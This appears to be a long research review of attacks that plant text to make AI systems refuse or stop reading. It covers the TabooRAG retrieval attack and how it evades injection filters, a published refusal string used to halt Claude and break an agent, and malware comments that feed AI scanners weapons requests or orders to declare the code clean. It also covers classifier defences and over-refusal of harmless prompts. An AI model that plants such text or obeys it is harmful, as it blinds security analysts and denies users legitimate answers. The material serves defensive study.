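The attacker can't see the target's library, so the writer invents a small one, including documents that contain an answer. A retriever checks whether the planted document ranks near the top. If it does, the surrogate tries to answer the question and the judge reads the reply. After a failure, the writer tries again with a record of what didn't work, for up to two rounds of 20 attempts. The attacker then plants the finished document without testing it on the target.

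The writer also keeps a list of strategies that have worked and consults it for similar questions. The list cut the average number of attempts from 18.8 to 7.3. It also raised the success rate against GPT-5.2 from 46.3% to 76.3% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In one comparison, TabooRAG needed about nine model calls per question, while the jamming search needed almost 4,000.

TabooRAG's success rates don't measure how often an ordinary rewrite causes a refusal, because they depend on this repeated selection and because nothing leads the teacher's rewriting model to invent restrictions.

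### Success rates

Li and colleagues drew 200 questions from each of three public datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, which consists of web searches. GPT-5.2 classed 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risky subject. The table shows the percentage of questions that each target model stopped answering, averaged over five runs.

| Target | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
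|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.6 | 50.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8 | 53.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1 | 46.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2 | 56.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2 | 65.0 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the surrogate, so its row doesn't show transfer. The other eight rows do, and GPT-5.2 has the highest rate on two of the three sets.

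The 94.5% success rate comes from a small sample. The researchers excluded questions that a target couldn't answer even without the attack, and the published percentages imply that GPT-5.2 could answer only about 65 of the 200 HotpotQA questions. Excluding the others was right, because counting them would have raised it to 98.5%.

The attack failed on GPT-5.2 mostly because the retriever did not return the document. On Natural Questions, the document reached the top five for 82.4% of questions, and GPT-5.2 failed to answer about 93% of those questions (76.3 divided by 82.4). The same calculation gives 22% for jamming and 6% for MutedRAG.

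GPT-5.2 both wrote the documents and judged the replies, which could have biased the results. People checked 17,300 of its judgements and found that it had wrongly counted 0.8% of the answers as refusals and missed 0.4% of the refusals.

### Refusing or not knowing

The models had instructions to reply "I don't know" if the documents didn't contain the answer, and the researchers counted that reply as a successful attack. A document could therefore succeed without triggering a safety refusal, just by pushing better sources out of the top five.

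Li and colleagues reran the questions behind 212 of these replies without that instruction, and the model explicitly refused 206 of them. They interpret these as safety refusals that the instruction had disguised. They may be right, but a model without a prescribed phrase has to decline in other words whatever its reason, so an explicit refusal isn't necessarily a safety refusal. Telling the two kinds of refusal apart is also difficult. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) labels safety refusals separately from refusals for lack of information, and its model judge agreed with human annotators 85% of the time.

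A more convincing experiment from the same paper also gave the model every document known to contain the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.2 still failed to answer 77.8% of the time. In the same test, the rate for an older attack that plants five documents per question fell from 42.8% to 3.7%, so that attack had worked mainly by crowding out the good sources. TabooRAG evidently changes how the model responds to sources that contain the answer.

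### How filters changed the older attacks

Li and colleagues also tested each attack against Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta for detecting prompt injection, which screened every new document before it entered the library. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions before and after this screening. The fake safety warning, an attack from an earlier benchmark called SafeRAG, tells the model to refuse.

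| Attack | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | GPT-5.2, before | GPT-5.2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 63.7% | 5.8% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| MutedRAG | 74.8% | 12.2% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Fake safety warning | 40.8% | 6.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 61.6% | 60.5% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

On Llama-3-8B, jamming and MutedRAG both beat TabooRAG, but only when the filter was off. The fake safety warning did even better on HotpotQA, blocking up to 99% of questions without the filter but at most 7.2% with it. All three attacks contain either commands or gibberish, which such a filter can detect, whereas a TabooRAG document reads like ordinary, if worrying, reference text.

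Across all nine models and three question sets, the filter lowered TabooRAG's average success rate only from 66.2% to 62.1%. The best older attack in each setting averaged 37.1% after filtering.

The filter screened only new documents, and Li and colleagues don't report how many harmless ones it would have kept out. In the *InjecGuard* experiments, several detectors of this type flagged a large share of the harmless sentences that contained suspicious words.

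Training the assistant to resist prompt injection had mixed effects on jamming when Shafran and colleagues tested two methods on 20 questions. When the attack aimed for an "I don't know" reply from a Llama model, StruQ raised its success rate from 60% to 80%, while SecAlign lowered it to 15%. Both methods teach a model to ignore commands in documents, but jamming documents contain no commands.

### Other defences

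Many defences look for text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. The jamming documents had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents, so this check catches them easily. It also catches most MutedRAG documents, but the perplexity scores of TabooRAG documents overlap with those of normal text.

Li and colleagues tested six further defences with GPT-5.2 as the target:

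| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rephrase the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Run Prompt-Guard on every retrieved passage | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Drop passages that don't fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Check whether the sources justify a refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Reject implausible new documents | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
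| Reject new documents that resemble fake news | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

These refusals pass a check on whether the sources justify them, because the planted document does. The fake-news classifier worked best on Natural Questions and hardly at all on MS-MARCO. Its threshold lets through about 95% of ordinary passages, so it would wrongly reject around 5,000 of every 100,000 harmless documents.

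Running Prompt-Guard on every retrieved passage slightly raised the attack's success rate on two of the three sets. Li and colleagues suggest that such filters sometimes remove a harmless passage containing the answer and leave the planted document in place. The increases are small enough that they could be due to chance.

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed may prefer not to trigger any kind of block. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) consider refusals too conspicuous. Their planted documents instead lead the model to write fluent replies that discuss the subject without answering the question, which worked more than 79% of the time. Users would probably blame gaps in the library.

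### Do models share refusal criteria?

Li and colleagues explain TabooRAG's transfer between models by what they call alignment homogeneity. Different companies train their models to avoid similar kinds of harm, so a document that one model treats as a reason to refuse should have the same effect on others.

The study tested the attack on Natural Questions, using each of the nine models in turn as the surrogate. When the target was a different model, the attack succeeded 42% to 85% of the time. Documents developed on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 83.3% of questions. This rate is far above the 19% maximum for jamming between models, though the two studies used different models.

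The attack can also work when the writer, surrogate and target come from three different companies. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the writer and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the surrogate, GPT-5.2 failed to answer 60.2% of the Natural Questions. The rate was 16 points higher when GPT-5.2 wrote the documents itself. This doesn't seem to be because models are more vulnerable to their own writing, since DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote nothing in either experiment, showed an even larger difference, and Qwen3-32B was no more vulnerable to its own documents than to GPT-5.2's.

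The researchers also tested whether a document that blocks one model tends to block the others. Let *C* be the number of models, out of nine, that a document blocks, and *p* the share of documents that block a given model. If the models reacted independently, the variance of *C* would be the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the nine models. The actual variance was 3.2 times as large, so some documents blocked nearly every model and others blocked very few.

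Results on one company's models also helped predict results on another's. When one document blocked a model and another didn't, ranking them by results from other model families gave the correct order about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Agreement between individual pairs of models was weaker, averaging 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate analysis, one shared pattern accounted for about 37% of the variation between results, and the rest came from differences between models and from chance. The term "homogeneity" therefore somewhat overstates the finding.

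The pattern could have causes other than shared refusal criteria. A document that the retriever misses fails on every model, but the 37% comes from 330 cases in which the retriever had found the document. The pattern also remained after the researchers accounted for the words and short phrases in each question and document. Still, some documents may be better written than others, and some questions may have weak sources that any model would readily disregard. Models might also share a tendency to accept official-sounding text, which would produce the same results without any shared criteria for what is dangerous.

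The models' internal states partly support the safety explanation. Li and colleagues found the direction in which these states differ between requests a model refuses and those it answers. TabooRAG documents moved the states towards refusal in all five open models they examined, while the older attacks did so clearly only in Llama-3-8B.

Models can still respond very differently to the same documents. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired harmless questions with mixtures of harmless and harmful documents. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. The mixtures in this study contained harmful text, whereas TabooRAG's documents give the model a reason to refuse. Models may be more alike in when they treat a subject as off limits than in how they respond to a harmless question accompanied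 by harmful text.

### Would the same documents trigger a safety classifier?

None of these experiments measured whether a planted document makes a separate safety classifier block a conversation. Prompt-Guard is a classifier, but it screens for hidden instructions, not prohibited content, and it let most TabooRAG documents through.

There are reasons to expect some carry-over. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, which would include a planted document. Guard models also cover many of the kinds of harm that assistants learn to avoid.

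However, TabooRAG works by convincing an assistant that it shouldn't answer, whereas a classifier only checks for prohibited content. A document that describes somebody's name as legally confidential may lead an assistant to withhold the name, but it contains nothing about weapons or hacking for a classifier to detect.

The type of restriction in a document affects whether it would also trigger a classifier. In a run with Qwen3-32B as the writer, the successful documents for HotpotQA relied mostly on legal and privacy restrictions. If GPT-5.2's documents did the same, the 94.5% result is the one least likely to carry over to a classifier. For MS-MARCO, which contains more medical and how-to questions, the successful documents more often warned of physical harm. Such warnings use the kind of alarming words that guard models are known to flag in harmless text. MutedRAG documents would probably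 trigger a classifier most often, since they contain a real harmful request. Flagging one would be correct, even though the user had done nothing wrong.

Guard models don't seem to react uniformly to retrieved documents. She and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia passages changed Llama Guard 4's verdict on 24% of harmful requests, the highest rate of any guard model they tested, though its rate on harmless requests was the lowest. Replacing the relevant passages with random ones made verdicts more stable for three of the five guard models and less stable for the other two. Those passages weren't written to cause a block, but the short insertions that Zhang, Xiong and Mao designed to cause one also transferred unevenly between guard models.

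In the jamming study, a separate filter blocked harmless questions without any attack. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answer when asked where *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question triggered its filter for sexually explicit content. Shafran and colleagues mention this only in passing, and it involves no model-written text, but it shows that a RAG system can fail to answer because of a classifier as well as because the model refuses.

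The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could give an assistant the same harmless question with a TabooRAG document and with an ordinary one on the same subject, then use the API's codes to tell classifier blocks from refusals, as Jordan did for short prompts.

A block could do more damage than a refusal. The jamming documents never appeared in searches for unrelated questions, so a user who got a refusal could move on to another subject. A block on the whole conversation, however, could remain in place after the user changed the subject, and asking the same question in a new chat would probably retrieve the same document.

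## Text planted in web pages and malware to make an AI stop reading

Outside the laboratory, people have planted text to stop AI systems for at least two reasons. Some site owners wanted to keep Claude away from their pages, so they used a test string that Anthropic had published. The string worked until Anthropic disabled it in 2026. Some malware authors added requests for help with nuclear or biological weapons to keep AI tools from examining their code. These requests may have stopped some tools, but nobody appears to have shown publicly that they got malware past a security product.

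### Anthropic's test string

Developers who used Claude had to make sure their software could handle a classifier stopping a reply partway through. Testing this with a real request about weapons would have been awkward, and the result might have varied between attempts. Anthropic therefore documented a test string, a label followed by a long code, that developers could send as a prompt to get a refusal.

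The string also worked inside other text. An attacker could put it in a support ticket, an error log, a shared chat or a document that a RAG system would retrieve, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. Because applications resend earlier messages, one copy could block every later turn until somebody removed it. Frichette considers this a risk in how developers handle untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude.

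Aphyr, a software blogger, added the string to every page of the blog to try to reduce spam written by language models. At least one other site owner also added it. When Aphyr asked Claude what was on one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. On 13 February, cerement (2026) posted the string in *of agents and refusals* and mentioned that it had been circulating a couple of days earlier.

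The method had limits. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work. In Aphyr's tests, Claude also ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs and stopped only when the page's markup labelled it as code. The string had no effect on other companies' models.

A person who made a harmless request about one of these pages got a notice from Claude about safety filters. The notice did not mention a test string, so the person could easily have taken the block for a false positive. Some user complaints from that period may therefore have been caused by the string rather than by a classifier's judgement, although no complaint is known to have involved it.

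### Disrupted agents

The string could do more damage to an agent that browses the web unsupervised. *The Refusal String Attack*, by clawtom, describes how somebody put the string on an agent's Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing Claude's "killswitch". Each of the agent's scheduled sessions ended when it read that page.

The operators took twelve hours to find the cause. The sessions produced no error message, and the logs showed usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. The operators first removed the agent's Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept failing, presumably because the saved history already contained the string. They fixed the problem by clearing the history and having the software replace the string before Claude could read it.

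The agent, which runs on Claude, wrote this account, so some details may be wrong. But the silent failure fits the warning in Anthropic's developer documentation that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. In a batch of requests, a refused request is also marked "succeeded".

Silent failure matters most when the AI is checking something. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of an automated reviewer that reads a submitted document and then decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the reviewer stops before running any, and the record can look like a normal completion. An applicant could use the string to avoid an audit, or a user to avoid a bot that enforces a service's rules. Frichette also points to malware that used the string.

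Frichette reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic had patched the behaviour so that the string no longer triggers a refusal. Pages that still contain the string presumably no longer stop Claude from reading them. Anthropic has also removed the string from its documentation. *Streaming refusals*, a later version of the same page with sample code for Opus 4.7, still includes the advice about resetting a conversation but not the test string.

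### What a fixed string can test

clawtom compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag on purpose so that people can check that the program is running. A scanner that flags the EICAR file may still miss most real viruses.

The same applies to Anthropic's string. Suppose one classifier wrongly blocks 1 harmless text in 1,000 and another wrongly blocks 1 in 5. If both are set to stop at the test string, both will pass the test every time. The developer can learn from the test whether the application shows a sensible message, clears the history and tries again, but not how often real users will be blocked or on what subjects.

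A block caused by the string isn't a false positive either, because the system did what Anthropic built it to do. Olejnik similarly distinguishes reserved strings, which have the same effect every time, from safety keywords, whose effect is less predictable because it depends on policy and context. Only the keywords involve a judgement that could be brittle.

A model that paraphrased a page would probably drop or alter the string, which would then stop working, while a paraphrased request for a weapon would still be a request for a weapon. Before the patch, another company's model could in principle have copied the string while rewriting a web page, and a user could then have given the result to Claude. This would have looked like one model's text triggering another's safety block, but nobody seems to have reported a case.

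### The Hades packages

In June 2026, security companies found a wave of malware called Hades in PyPI, the public library that programmers install Python packages from. The Hacker News (2026) counted 37 malicious files across 19 packages in the first reports, and Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* added 23 more. Some were altered versions of real research tools, such as tools for matching patients' symptoms with genetic conditions. The malware steals passwords, access keys and other credentials from programmers' computers, then uses them to spread.

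The main malicious file in many of these packages opens with a long comment, a note that the computer skips when it runs the file. But a language model that reads the file from the top processes the comment before any of the code. According to Socket, the comment contains fake system instructions and material that violates AI companies' policies.

Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that the comment tells the model it is running without safety guidelines, then asks for biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers apparently want the model to refuse, so that it doesn't read the malware further down.

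StepSecurity describes the opening text differently, as an instruction to ignore the code below, declare the package clean and write a favourable report. The comment may have contained both kinds of text, or the companies may have looked at different versions. A model that follows planted instructions might call the package clean, while a more cautious model might refuse to continue. Either result could help an attacker, but a defence against one won't necessarily stop the other.

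OSV's *MAL-2026-5314* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software, states that the weapons text causes AI scanners to skip the file entirely, but names no scanner. Socket says more cautiously that the text can cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines", meaning software that passes a file to a language model without clearly separating it from the instructions. Searching for known patterns, analysing the code's structure and watching what the program does all still work.

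*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's report, and a reader asked whether the text had failed to stop Socket's own AI scanner. The report describes the scanner's successful analysis of one malicious package. That success doesn't show whether the text works, because the package contained only a loader, a small program that looks for the main file elsewhere, and the scanner had no weapons text to read.

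### GuardBreaker

The second case came to light in late August. ESET, a Slovak security company, found a script that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a decoy request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon, a technique ESET named GuardBreaker. The script was meant to install a loader that brings in further malware.

The group had used other tricks to avoid analysis. In recent attacks, its malware also checked whether common analysis programs were running on the computer. ESET takes the decoy as a sign that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences. That seems reasonable, though a comment takes almost no effort to add and the group may have included it just in case.

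Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, adds that Ukraine's computer emergency team had already documented the infection chain in a July advisory. So at least one team had found the attack, but the decoy may still have delayed an AI tool.

In both cases, the planted comments ask for weapons, whereas the teacher's worksheet contains nothing prohibited. A classifier that flags such a comment has identified its content correctly. The mistake, if there is one, is treating the comment as a request from the analyst, who only wants to know whether the file is dangerous. MutedRAG exploits the same mistake. It mostly fails on newer assistants, but a separate classifier might react more strongly to the same text.

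### How common it is and how often it works

The best figures come from Talos, Cisco's security research group. In September 2026, *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presented the group's toolkit for finding and tracking malware that involves AI. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) then used the toolkit's findings to survey malware containing natural-language text meant to influence AI analysis. The survey covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

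That is fewer than five samples a month. The number can't be turned into a share of all malware because it includes only what a dedicated search found, and such a search may miss text with unfamiliar wording. None of the four families is called Hades or GuardBreaker, though security companies often give the same malware different names.

The oldest family, from January 2025, has a comment that falsely describes the script to AI tools as a harmless prime number generator, rather than trying to provoke a refusal. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four separate attackers. The technique evidently spreads by copying, which shows that attackers think it might work but doesn't show that it does. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes another early sample, which contained a command for AI models to ignore their instructions.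 It failed against some of the models the researchers tried.

The best techniques in the Talos survey steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The survey also includes attempts to persuade the AI, so this figure doesn't measure how often text about weapons makes an AI stop reading.

The value of a 35% success rate to an attacker depends on how many scanners the malware has to get past. A public package may be removed for everybody if even one scanner flags it. If five scanners examine the package and the planted text works on each one 35% of the time, independently, the chance that it works on all five is 0.35^5, or about 0.5%. The real chance is probably higher, because several scanners may run on the same company's model, so their results probably aren't independent. In a targeted attack such as GuardBreaker, the malware may only have to get past the one scanner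 the victim uses, in which case the chance is still 35%.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the planted text because it has to be readable to a language model. That is true of a comment that attackers copy word for word, but it may be less true of text that they rewrite for each attack, because a search has to distinguish it from ordinary comments, which are also readable. Prompt-Guard let through most of TabooRAG's documents even though they were readable.

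### Did any named product fail?

No public report appears to show a named security product judging malware safe because it contained weapons text. ESET names no product that GuardBreaker stopped, and neither Socket nor OSV names one that Hades got past. The reports establish what the text says and, fairly convincingly, what the attackers wanted from it, but not whether it ever helped them.

The closest to a demonstration is an informal test. Tom's Hardware reports that a user of the social network X asked Claude Fable to scan the Hades file and got the "Chat paused" notice. The publication calls this "by no means scientific" and expects dedicated malware scanners to be configured more suitably.

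The test also lacks a control. The file's disguised credential-stealing code could trigger Fable's cybersecurity classifier even without the comment. To check, the user would have to resubmit the file without the comment. If the chat still paused, the weapons text might have made no difference.

Even if the comment did cause the pause, the user wasn't deceived. A paused chat doesn't tell the user that a package is safe, unlike the reply in Tom's Hardware's hypothetical, where a developer asks about malware and is told that everything is fine. A refusal lets malware through only if a person or a program treats the missing answer as a sign that the package is safe. An automated pipeline could well do this, particularly if it records Anthropic's refusals as successful responses and doesn't check their content.

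### Who is at fault?

John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, warned that aggressive refusals create blind spots. In a related comment in The Washington Times about hackers who deceive models with role play, he said that models have to distinguish the real situation from invented ones. A model that stops reading whenever weapons come up can't do this, and it treats an analyst who finds a request for a bomb in a stranger's file like somebody who wants to build one.

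Attackers can also predict these blind spots quite easily. AI companies announce which subjects they restrict, and any subscriber can test a piece of text on a public model before putting it into malware. The wider a company sets its safety margin, the more text will trigger a block. A safeguard that stops a model at the first mention of a weapon is of little use to malware analysts, and Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, argues that defenders need to be able to customise AI guardrails to keep their advantage over attackers.

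Others blame the software around the model. Socket describes the trick as a problem for tools that feed a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, and Fetterman wants tools to treat all text inside a sample as evidence, never as instructions. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* adds that a pipeline creates the blind spot itself when it counts a refusal as a clean result. On this view, the model can be as cautious as its maker likes if the software handles refusals correctly.

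ESET partly agrees with both sides. It tells businesses not to let a single model decide whether code is safe, but it traces the weakness to language models themselves, which can't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the material they should examine. If ESET is right, a developer can reduce the problem by marking a file as untrusted but can't be sure of solving it.

Marking the file as untrusted should help most against the text StepSecurity describes. That text gives the model orders, and a model is probably less likely to follow orders marked as coming from a suspect file. It is much less clear that marking helps against weapons text when a separate classifier does the blocking, because the weapons request is still in the text the classifier checks. The label would help only if the classifier took it into account, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether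 any classifier does.

Removing comments before the model reads the file isn't a complete solution either. In the discussion under Schneier's post, a reader noted that the same words could go into variable names or code that never runs. Removing the comments also discards evidence, since a request for a nuclear weapon in a software package strongly suggests that something is wrong with it.

The pipeline is probably the more serious fault, because malware gets through only if the software accepts a file that the model never finished reading. But fixing the pipeline doesn't fully answer Scott-Railton's objection. If every refusal goes to a human analyst, an attacker can no longer get malware past the scanner this way, but can still stop the AI from analyzing any file by adding a few words to it. Defenders would then lose the AI's help on the files that attackers most want to keep it from reading.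 How much this matters depends on how often the text actually stops a model, and the 35% figure is only a rough upper estimate of that.

### Who wrote the planted text?

None of these reports identifies a language model as the author of the planted text. The test string came from Anthropic. The comment in the oldest Talos family spread in exact copies, with no sign that a model had rephrased it. The GuardBreaker request is short and leaves out a grammatical article, a slip people make far more often than language models.

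The Hades comment is long enough that a model could have helped write it, but there is no published evidence that one did. It is also uncertain who was behind the comment. OSV attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, but Zscaler notes that the group had released the worm's source code on 12 May, so anyone could have adapted it after that.

A model could easily write such text, and could vary it for each attack so that searches for a known comment would miss it. TabooRAG demonstrates the method on question-answering systems, not malware scanners. So far, the known attackers seem to have used text simple enough for anyone to write.

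## Defences and what they cost

A safety classifier that blocks the teacher's flu worksheet needs to be more accurate. But flagging a weapons request hidden in malware is correct, so that problem has to be fixed in the software around the classifier. Altering or screening the text beforehand has worked poorly so far. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two such defences, and both made guard models much less accurate on ordinary traffic. Injection filters let most TabooRAG documents through.

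### Classifiers with better judgement

Anthropic's current filters descend from a system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The system's constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful, but not trained to refuse, wrote examples of both permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then created more examples by translating these, having a language model paraphrase them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. The paraphrasing should help with rewrites like the teacher's, because it trains the classifier to classify a text and its rewording the same way, but the headline results don't isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

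The 2025 system used two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other scored the reply after every token without seeing the prompt. Because the second classifier couldn't detect encoded replies, the first also had to block attempts to agree on a code with the assistant. That may be one reason encoded strings still trigger Anthropic's filters.

In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 more per 10,000 requests, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. The paper's best-known result, and its best evidence of security, is that testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They were testing an earlier prototype, which refused far more requests than the system described above.

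*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past this design. Some had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked innocent by itself. Others scattered a forbidden question through code and asked the model to put the question back together. The design's successor, an exchange classifier, checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it.

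Reading the reply in context should also help some harmless users, since ten quiz questions about vaccines look harmless when read alongside a worksheet. But the exchange classifier still judges the prompt alone before the model starts to write. If the teacher's three pages score too high at that point, the model doesn't write a reply.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap check in front of it. Only text that the cheap check finds suspicious goes on to the expensive one. For a harmless text,

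chance of a block = P(escalated) × P(blocked | escalated).

The lightweight first check can therefore be oversensitive without inconveniencing many users. In the production version, it escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so roughly 1 in 110 escalated exchanges was blocked. However, harmful text that the first check misses never reaches the better one.

The cheap check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal numbers that the assistant computes anyway while it writes. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, and a small separate model about 8 billion. In training, the probe's score at each token is an average over the last 16:

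average score = (*z*<sub>t</sub> + *z*<sub>t−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16,

where a positive *z* means "probably harmful". Suppose one alarming word scores +8 and the fifteen tokens before it score −2 each (invented numbers). The average is about −1.4, so the text still counts as harmless. In use, a running average does the same job. The training also penalises a confident false alarm heavily, because one flag is enough to end a reply. This is a sensible answer to the problem of single suspicious words, but it gives much less protection to a rewrite that sounds alarming for a whole paragraph.

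Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, a weakness that matters for the teacher. The probe's score also still counts after escalation, because the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. If the threshold were zero, the second classifier could override the probe only if it were somewhat more confident than the probe.

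The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing, relative to the older pair | High-risk jailbreaks per million test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
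| Two exchange classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first (production version) | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025. Most of the drop probably came from something other than the new architecture, such as different training data, thresholds or traffic, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Replacing the small first classifier with the probe seems to have slightly reduced accuracy, since refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, but it also cut computing by a factor of eight. All of these refusal rates include correct blocks, and none measures how often the system blocks biology teachers in particular.

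The saving in computing is much more certain than the gain in security, because the figures in the second-to-last column are based on just 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found about four successful attacks on the production version, so finding only one could be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

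A company's rules can easily affect how often users are blocked more than the quality of its classifier does. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% figure on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, with rules about weapons of mass destruction. Six months later, Fable 5 launched with rules that called for blocking most biology, so no classifier architecture could have kept blocks rare for biologists.

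Other companies also start with a check that takes little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in pictures, whose first layer used little compute and rejected the vast majority of negative examples. According to *Exstill*, Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the combination beats Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The hardest part was getting the probe to work on long inputs, such as pasted documents, as well as short ones, such as benchmark prompts. OpenAI sometimes runs a slower model that reasons about safety alongside the conversation so that the user doesn't have to wait, but a harmful reply may then reach the user before the check is finished.

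In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that planted text can overload guard models that reason at length by trapping them in very long analyses. They also found that a hard limit on the analysis either lets unchecked actions through or blocks legitimate users.

### Training on harmless prompts that look harmful

Developers can also teach a model the difference directly, by training it on suspicious-looking requests paired with helpful answers. Wu and colleagues used their search method to write 3,000 such requests, separate from their test set, and had GPT-4o write a helpful answer and a refusal for each. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on this data and on ordinary safety data.

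The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, as judged by a GPT model. JailbreakV is a set of real attacks, so a high refusal rate is good there. The other three tests contain harmless prompts, and the SGTest prompts are about Singapore. Preference training uses both answers and trains the model to favour the helpful one.

| Further training | JailbreakV | XSTest | SGTest | EvoRefuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
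| None | 60 | 10 | 15 | 66 |
| Safety data only | 81 | 55 | 54 | 98 |
| Safety data and OR-Bench | 70 | 10 | 17 | 44 |
| Safety data and PHTest | 73 | 10 | 14 | 41 |
| Safety data and Wu's requests | 74 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| The same, with preference training | 67 | 5 | 6 | 23 |

With harmless examples added to its safety data, the model refused 74% or 67% of harmful requests, depending on the version. The original Llama refused 60%, and the model trained only on safety data refused 81%. The harmless examples therefore lowered refusals of harmful requests by 7 or 14 points, but few developers would want to release the safety-only model, which refused 55% of XSTest. On two sets of plainly harmful requests, every version refused at least 95%.

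The fall from 66% to 25% on the EvoRefuse test overstates the method's benefit, because the same search produced the training and test prompts. The smaller gains on the other two tests are a fairer measure. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Refusals fell to 49% on the EvoRefuse test but rose slightly on XSTest and from 15% to 22% on SGTest.

The kind of harmless example used in safety training matters a good deal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) observes that harmful training requests also contain harmless parts. A model that learns to refuse a request for an email that tricks an accountant into sending money may also become more likely to refuse requests for harmless emails to accountants. The method extracts these harmless parts and builds ordinary requests around them. Llama 2 refused far fewer harmless prompts when trained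 on these requests than when trained on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and it still became safer on harmful ones. It also needed fewer harmless examples. Simply adding more everyday questions may therefore do little for the harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

Some defences also use up test questions by training on them. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), half of the training prompts are harmless, and a tenth of those come from OR-Bench. A model trained this way should do well on OR-Bench whether or not it has learned anything general. If OR-Bench's panel mislabelled any of these prompts as harmless, training on them also teaches the model to answer harmful requests.

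All three studies train the assistant and leave any separate safety classifier unchanged. Li and Liu's injection detector and Anthropic's biology filter for Fable 5 showed that the same approach can work on classifiers. Anthropic did not report how much harmful content the filter missed, and users waited two months for the improvement. Anthropic justified the wait by saying that getting the filter right first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

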